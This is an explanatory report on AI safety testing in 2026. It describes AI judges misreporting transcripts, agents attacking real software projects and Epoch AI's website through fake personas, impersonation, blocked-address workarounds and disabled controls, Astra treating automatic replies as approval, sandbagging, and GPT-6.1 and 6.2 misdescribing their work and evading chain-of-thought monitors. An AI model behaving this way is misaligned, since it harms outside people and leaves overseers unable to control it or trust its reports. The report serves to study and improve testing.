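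Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never misbehaves in them could still misbehave up to about 16% of the time. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to some of the models as they went, so they warn against treating the figures as a ranking. Some of the researchers work or have worked at Anthropic, whose model has the best results in the table.

Claude did worst in Lynch and colleagues' third experiment, however. Developers increasingly have AI models judge other models' transcripts, and the experiment tested whether a judge would lie about a transcript to influence how a developer trains its models. Each judge read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a system of political surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct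 answer was always no. But the researchers also told the judge that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a "yes" would count against the refusal, the model was wrong in 16.7% of calls on the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Judges from other developers were wrong in at most 14.4% of calls under the original rule, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral.

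A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label. When the researchers offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges chose it in most of their answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

The experiment shows that an AI judge can read a transcript correctly and still report it wrongly, and a developer who sees only the label could not tell. This is a problem for anyone who uses AI to search for hidden risks. Anthropic, for example, relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts in its search for break-ins. The experiment is not evidence that Claude misreported any of them, because the judges in it were protecting refusals they approved of.

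### Attacks on the live internet, then in simulation

AISI made its most alarming discovery about what models do unasked in July 2026, while comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' hacking safeguards turned off and internet access turned on so that the agents could download tools. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

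A review of the runs found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 must have taken its 17 in nine of its 43 runs. The other five models took no such actions.

Most of the actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created several fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.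 Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but the runs influenced one another, so that figure isn't a general failure rate.

Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task to solve it. Agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

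AISI found no resulting harm, so this counts as a test that revealed a risk before harm occurred. But AISI admits that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance. If the maintainer had been less careful, the test itself would have caused harm.

In September AISI published results from a safer test of the same kind of attack, with every outside target simulated. It had tested Astra before the model's release, again with the hacking safeguards off. Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Like Mythos 5, Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers, and it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

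Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, but nobody was there to refuse. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. In another set of AISI's pre-release runs, Astra showed it in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access, Astra showed it in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

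After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This reverses the ranking from AISI's simulation, in which Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results may be accurate, since the two tests put the models in different situations. But AISI's simulation matters more for deciding whether to give Astra access to real systems, because it showed that Astra has the tendency in at least some conditions, and a perfect score in other conditions doesn't change that. OpenAI's own system card for Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment tests.

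### Tests with a known answer

When testers find nothing wrong with a model, they can't tell whether it has no faults or they missed them. Some researchers deal with this by planting a fault themselves. One team trains a hidden objective into a model, and other teams try to discover it without knowing how the first team trained the model.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers, and reward models have biases that the model being trained can exploit. The researchers taught their model about a long list of invented biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for catering to some of them. It then catered to the others too, which suggests that it had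 acquired a general aim of pleasing the reward model rather than just a set of separate habits. They also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to get the model to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the objective. It is plausible that the extra access made the difference, but the evidence is thin because only one team worked without it.

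Anthropic later gave AI agents a similar job. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents did much worse than the three human teams, but a developer can run them on every model it trains.

AISI used the same idea in late 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The investigators could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from weak ones. Further training on the task was the most dependable way to bring out the hidden skill, but it sometimes improved the weak models too, which would cause false alarms.

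An objective that researchers planted may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident, so these success rates do not apply directly to real models. They are more useful for comparing methods.

In a related experiment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic tested whether flawed training exercises would cause a model to misbehave. It trained the model on 80 real exercises that earlier models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model without this training did nothing as severe in the hacking simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

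If training exercises that reward cheating produce dangerous models, developers can look for such exercises before training, earlier than any test of a finished model. When Anthropic paused changes to its training exercises for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including rewards for cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

Developers can also notice unwanted behavior as it develops. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and returned to a version that had not yet learned this behavior.

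### Whether tests had warned of the 2026 break-ins

If testing finds risks early, earlier tests should have revealed some of the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents. The first incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into a third party's system in January. Anthropic did not find out until August. In a February 11 report on the risk that the finished model would sabotage work, Anthropic wrote that the model had, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and had aggressively acquired login tokens when staff tried it out internally. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", NDTV reported.

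This finding came too late to prevent the break-in, but about six months before the break-in was discovered. In the January run, the early version had used a stolen password, which is close to what staff saw in the pilot. From February, Anthropic had both a published description of the behaviour and an unread record of it doing real damage to someone's security.

Anthropic says that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults seen in the later incidents, biased reasoning and recklessness. For recklessness, it cites Mythos Preview using low-level access to running programs to look for users' credentials. For biased reasoning, it cites Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. The second example may not have been a warning, because one of the incidents, Mythos 5's break-in to a company's systems, probably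 happened before the example was published. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a system card, published in June, and the break-in occurred during the kind of test that Anthropic runs before a release.

In the table, "warned" means an earlier published finding matched the incident in kind and severity. "Partly warned" means the finding was milder, concerned a different model or came after the incident. "Not warned" means the testers had seen nothing like the incident.

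| What happened | Earlier finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system | The finished model sends unauthorised emails and collects login tokens (published a few weeks later) | Partly warned |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company that it knows is real | The same findings, about Opus 4.6 | Partly warned |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package and breaks into a security company | Mythos Preview searches for users' credentials | Partly warned |
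| An internal Claude research model breaks into a company's application | Findings about other Claude models | Partly warned |
| Claude Mythos 5 has the skill to attack real organisations in AISI's runs | Mythos Preview completes AISI's 32-step attack | Warned |
| Claude Mythos 5 tries to deceive real people in AISI's runs | AISI finds cheating in all its hacking evaluations, but no deception of real people | Not warned |

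The tests gave full warning only of capability. After April, people had reason to expect that a successor to Mythos Preview could attack a company, but they were surprised that it would do so unasked and for so long. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Even the "partly warned" verdicts are generous, because they rest mostly on Anthropic's account of its own record and its categories are broad. Recklessness, for instance, covers most of what an agent could do wrong while pursuing a goal, so almost any incident will seem to have had a precedent. The login tokens are the most convincing match because the behaviour is so similar.

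The comparison also starts from the incidents, so it leaves out warnings that weren't followed by harm. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, but none of the 2026 break-ins involved blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in those tests, so the warning may have been false or may have led to a fix that worked.

OpenAI's models are not in the table because the clearest warnings about them did not come from published tests. OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package server in May and June, and the company built its test of whether models stay within their permitted targets only after the Hugging Face break-in. In March, the outside tester AISI had already published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests a closely related danger, whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

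Anthropic came close to having a timely warning for AISI. By July 24, it had found the run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. AISI dates the first unsanctioned action in its own runs to July 25. Anthropic made its discovery public on July 30.

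## What deliberate tests miss or overstate

Anthropic's usual pre-release checks gave no sign that Claude Mythos 5 would attack real companies. A dangerous model can pass such checks by luck, since a few hundred runs may not show a rare behaviour. It can also pass because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities, the tasks were too easy to measure them, the model recognised the test, or nobody had thought to test for the behaviour. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, and some have put outsiders at risk.

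### Skills that testers fail to bring out

Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what the most advanced systems can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. Someone who steals or misuses the model may set it up better than the testers did.

Small differences in set-up matter most in long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated takeover of a company network, and the model gets only one try at each step. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of runs (0.9^32). In ten runs, testers would probably never see a complete attack. If a better tool raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the attack in about 52% of runs.

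Tests can also underestimate a model by allowing too few attempts. A model that finds a working attack in one attempt out of ten will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but a criminal who lets it try 50 times has a 99% chance of success. Testers can narrow the gap by spending more on computing, writing better tools or training the model on the task, but they can't do this indefinitely. A model that underperforms on purpose also gets the same low score as one that lacks the skill.

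### Models that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness as the share of runs in which a model writes in its chain of thought that it is probably in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that believing they were in a test made models take fewer covert actions.

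These counts are rough. Anthropic notes that models do not always write out all their reasoning, so a model may recognise a test without the transcript showing it. A model may also write that a task looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway.

Newer models notice tests too. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, and its safety report on the model shows much higher evaluation awareness, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Thezvi thinks the evidence is mixed on whether this affected the results. In one piece of reasoning, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into software) because it would then become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason for behaving well would disappear if Argon thought nobody was going to write the paper.

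A model that knows it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The two newer Claude models that took harmful actions in Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 attack had first correctly stated that they were in a simulation. If they attacked only because they knew nobody could get hurt, their 30% rate overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 also wrote, while attacking real systems, that it was in a simulation, so a model's statement to that effect is a poor reason to dismiss what it did.

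### Test suites that run out of hard tasks

METR, whose researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR runs the model on many tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h the model's horizon, the chance of success is

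1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The number β determines how much that chance falls each time the task doubles in length.

METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, so it needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running short of them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated this length at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR could say only that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

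Suppose, for example, that the ten longest tasks in a suite each take a person eight hours, and that β is 1. A model that solves eight of the ten has an estimated horizon of about 21 hours. Solving one more, perhaps by luck, raises the estimate by about 16 hours, to 37.

A suite that is too easy hides only part of the danger, because testers can see that the model has reached the top of the scale but not how far above it the model is. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for models with a horizon of 40 hours, its staff could not tell from a result of "at least 16" whether to add them. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

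Adding longer tasks keeps a test suite useful for a while. METR's January figures imply that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a suite with tasks four times as long would last about six months more. Someone also has to establish how long the new tasks take, and a single 64-hour task would take a skilled person eight working days.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

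Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, sent the police a false tip after doing well in its safety tests. Anthropic had found it substantially better aligned than its predecessor, and it had given a harmless answer to more than 99% of single requests that broke the company's rules. Bölling reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment evaluation, the test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail.

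The perfect score and the false tip are compatible. The score means that Haiku 4.5 never used blackmail in the test's scenarios. Sending the police a false tip is a different act, which requires neither a threat to the model nor a secret to exploit. If the evaluation had given the model many opportunities to report invented crimes and it had declined them all, the false tip would have been evidence against the result. The evaluation didn't test this, so the tip shows a gap in its coverage.

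Training can widen such a gap if a developer fixes only the behaviour a test measures. Anthropic says it stopped the blackmail by training models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. It found that training worked better when the examples included good reasons for good behaviour. That should help in unfamiliar situations, but only tests of such situations can show whether it does. Anthropic measured biased reasoning, one of the faults behind its 2026 break-ins, with a new test it had kept out of training. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning of any Claude models it had released.

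After the break-ins, Anthropic also added a scenario inspired by the attack on Hugging Face and tasks that a model cannot complete without probing the boundaries of its sandbox. It expects that other gaps remain, and it describes designing tests that represent how a model behaves in real use as an open research problem. AISI was also surprised in July, when an agent sent malicious files to real people. It had never seen an agent target people in this way, according to Shivam in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*.

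### What a passed test is worth

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how dangerous such models tend to be in the first place and on how many dangerous ones the test catches. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and it raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

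(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

So a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models the test would have caught realise they are being tested and behave well. The test then catches only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a pass is 6.6%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 models.

| Out of 1,000 models | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
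|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the test catches them | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous, but they pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe, and they pass | 855 | 855 |
| Safe, but they set off a false alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Chance that an alarm is false | 36% | 53% |

The testers would not notice the change. They would see 915 models pass instead of 875 and could easily conclude that models were becoming safer. To tell the difference, they would need to estimate how many dangerous models the test catches, which is hard without deliberately planting faults in models, as Anthropic's auditing teams did.

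Even the better figure may be unacceptably high for some risks. A 2.3% chance that a model gives bad medical advice in a few cases is much less serious than a 2.3% chance that it will help someone start a pandemic.

### False alarms

False alarms are common in the table because most models are safe. If only 1% of models were dangerous, and the test still caught 80% of them, about 86% of the alarms would be false. Because of a false alarm, a developer may delay a useful model or block legitimate researchers from using it, and its staff may take the next alarm less seriously.

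Testers can also draw too strong a conclusion from an accurate measurement. In biology, exam-style tests had suggested that AI models could help amateurs a great deal with laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access.

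*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The participants attempted a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people against five.

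The result is evidence against a very large effect in novices, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. With about 76 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference only if AI raised the completion rate to roughly 22%, more than three times the internet group's rate. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, which is some sign of a modest benefit. In cell culture it succeeded 68.8% of the time against 55.3%, though chance could still explain the difference. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

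The trial also cannot show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills that the novices lacked. It tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The exam scores did show that the models knew a lot of virology, but they were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with that knowledge in the lab.

Tests of what models do without being asked can overstate danger because testers often build situations that leave a model few good options. Anthropic stressed that its blackmail scenarios were highly constructed and did not reflect typical use. A high rate of harmful behaviour in such a scenario shows that a model is capable of it under pressure, but forecasting how often it would happen in real use also requires knowing how often users create that pressure.

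### Why testers accept dangerous conditions

Many of the 2026 incidents happened because testers had removed protections that customers' models have. This is normal in hacking tests, for good reasons. Developers add classifiers, separate programs that recognise and block hacking, to the models they sell. If testers leave these on, they mostly learn how well the classifiers work. They also need to know what a criminal could do with the model after stealing it or getting around the classifiers.

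Testers also have good reasons to use realistic settings. AISI allowed internet access in its July tests because a real attacker would have it. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but the open connection left people outside AISI exposed.

Stricter isolation would protect outsiders, but it can make the test less informative. An agent without an internet connection can't download tools, so it may look less capable than it is. It may also realise from the missing connection that it is in a test. Testers can instead simulate the outside world, as AISI did for Astra, but models don't reliably judge whether such settings are real. The internal Anthropic model that broke into a company's application in 2026 had first checked whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

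### Forty agents at Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 a test went wrong even though it was not about hacking and the model's standard safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, wanted to see whether agents given an impossible task would take unauthorised actions. It told them to find the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the problems did not exist. It also told them never to stop or give up.

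On October 20 about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and the benchmark's private records, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy access point that Epoch had planted. They also attempted an SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary request. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by rereading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

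The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On October 23 some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's numerical address and connected to it directly. When the testers blocked the addresses the agents were using, one agent switched to another. When the testers added a proxy to stop direct connections, an agent fetched public pages through an outside service that reads websites for users. The agents had also turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done, and used it to exchange methods of attack.

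From October 26, Epoch took part knowingly, and the agents again had internet access. They sent the decoy more than 65,000 requests and made new attempts at SQL injection and impersonation. In separate tests with no network, Trajectory Labs gave agents a fake control that appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled it in all three runs that finished.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this independently. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it had mistakenly not asked Epoch for permission before the first test and had lacked additional protections. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on November 2.

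The case doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Trajectory Labs had set the agents an unreachable goal and kept urging them on, and Epoch's decoy gave them something to attack, which inflated the number of requests. Still, the agents had only been told to look something up, not to break into a website or pose as employees. In September, Anthropic said it considered the behaviour in its own models' incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Trajectory Labs' agents ran on another company's model, so the case doesn't refute Anthropic, but it does show that agents can attack a site without being told to.

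Detection was much faster than in the spring. Epoch saw the agents while they were active, and Trajectory Labs explained them within a day, whereas Anthropic took months to find its break-ins. The testers were quick because they were studying the agents' behaviour and so had planned to read the transcripts.

### Safer tests

Critics could conclude that such tests do more harm than good, since some of the incidents would not have happened without them. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three break-ins it reported in July. Defenders could reply that the tests exposed real faults in the models, and that testers can find the same faults with less risk to outsiders.

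Better containment would have prevented much of the trouble. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests that have nothing to do with hacking. But people have to build the isolation correctly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a flaw in the one server they could reach. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Trajectory Labs' second test supports this view, since the agents found a way around each new filter. Removing the connection is safer than filtering it, but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

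Live monitoring limits the damage when containment fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI's monitoring in July was not designed to follow a test as it ran. AISI now recommends that testers watch in real time and block actions outside the permitted scope. It also wants them to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and to assume from the start that a capable model may go beyond its task. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

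A monitor should check an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that nothing was real. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

Testers can also combine methods, so that one catches what another misses. In the invented example, 20 dangerous models out of 1,000 passed the first test. If a second test catches 80% of those, only four pass both, and the chance that a model that passes both is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If the same 20 models recognise both tests and pass them, the chance stays above 2% however carefully testers run the second.

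Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 shows the value of using different methods. Its staff revised their explanation only after they did more than read what the model wrote. Two tests that both relied on the model's account of itself would not have provided that check.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and their errors are independent, two tests will flag about 10% of safe models at least once, and ten tests will flag about 40%.

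## What developers do after a test result and after an incident

A warning makes people safer only if someone acts on it. Some AI developers have tried to decide in advance how they will respond, in documents called safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also made several unplanned decisions, some in response to test results and others because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

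### How a test result leads to action

A safety framework turns Karnofsky's if-then commitments into company policy. It names the capability thresholds, the tests for them, and the safeguards the developer must have ready before continuing. Setting these terms early helps because a company that has already paid for a finished model has a strong incentive to judge its safeguards good enough.

The developer also has to choose where the burden of proof lies. It can act only once a test proves that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can act as soon as it can no longer show that the model hasn't. The second, stricter rule causes more false alarms, but it suits capability tests, since a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

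OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical threshold for hacking. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
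- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement. The April 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides when a halt begins and ends.

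### Astra's first month as a possible Critical model

OpenAI followed the stricter rule with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in the model. Although it had no proof yet that Astra had them, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it ran more tests and strengthened its safeguards.

Some of the new evidence came from experts who tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a chain of attacks that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On September 1, after 25 days, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

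Two days later OpenAI began to release the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited number of organisations would get it first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities. The Critical rating therefore delayed the release and changed its terms but did not prevent it.

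OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra attacking someone unasked. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests that used tricks to get a model to help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tricks therefore worked about a fifth as often on Astra, but someone who tried eight unrelated ones would still have about an even chance of at least one working. For this reason, OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for hacking and has Astra refuse more kinds of request from accounts that look risky.

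To guard against attacks that the model was not asked to carry out, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI says that inside the company it now isolates the model more strictly, encrypts saved copies, monitors every run in full, and does not let staff use a model of this kind until it has been through an alignment evaluation.

OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but if another company's software started the task, the task just stops.

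The main weakness in this process is that one company, OpenAI, set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards sufficient. It was also preparing a new version of the framework at the time, in mid-August, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. A company has good reasons to revise its framework when a model first reaches the top level, but the framework is a weaker commitment if the company can rewrite it while deciding whether it has complied.

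### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests, the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its task without checking with the user. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not report which two.

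The fault seems to have come with an improvement in GPT-6.1's ability to finish difficult tasks instead of giving up early. The model sometimes tried to use outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

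So a propensity evaluation stopped this release, although a Critical capability rating had not stopped the previous one. This decision was also easier, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and also sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. It also notes that the release came just before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

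The new model, GPT-6.2, was not clearly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar results on most alignment evaluations but says it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. It showed more evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model was easier to trick than before, and adjusted which requests it refuses. OpenAI made the version with the fewest restrictions on hacking available to a smaller, separately approved group.

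OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its own work, and GPT-6.2 still had a similar problem. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misdescribing an action, and GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at avoiding both. But without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough to pass or OpenAI lowered its standard. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads an unchanged score as a sign that developers are falling behind.

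### What the developers stopped after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing whole categories of work, mostly for a few weeks. The table compares these pauses with the two decisions about Astra.

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped, and for how long | Known cost | Had outsiders already suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays and restricts GPT-6 Astra | Tests, with lessons from Hugging Face | Parts of development and release, for several weeks | Delay, and interruptions to legitimate work | Not from Astra, as far as is known |
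| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | The public release, for good | No new Astra until November 17 | Not from GPT-6.1, as far as is known |
| OpenAI pauses training in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and early results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks; the largest planned run, until August 28 | "Great cost and delays" to research | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | An agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, 11 days | A great deal of computing power for security tests | None reported from this event |
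| Anthropic pauses tests and training in the summer | Break-ins by Claude models | Outside hacking evaluations, at most 39 days; riskier training exercises, several weeks | No figure published | Yes |
| Anthropic cuts live internet access in October | Claude's unapproved actions on real websites | Live access in internal evaluations, with no end date | Some public benchmarks dropped or moved offline | Minimal impact, by Anthropic's account |

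OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the two weeks to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI said it also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The table's description of the cost is OpenAI's wording, and the company gave no figure.

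Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons for that pause: an incident (the Hugging Face break-in) and test results (early evidence that Astra might be Critical). Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the test results alone would have been enough.

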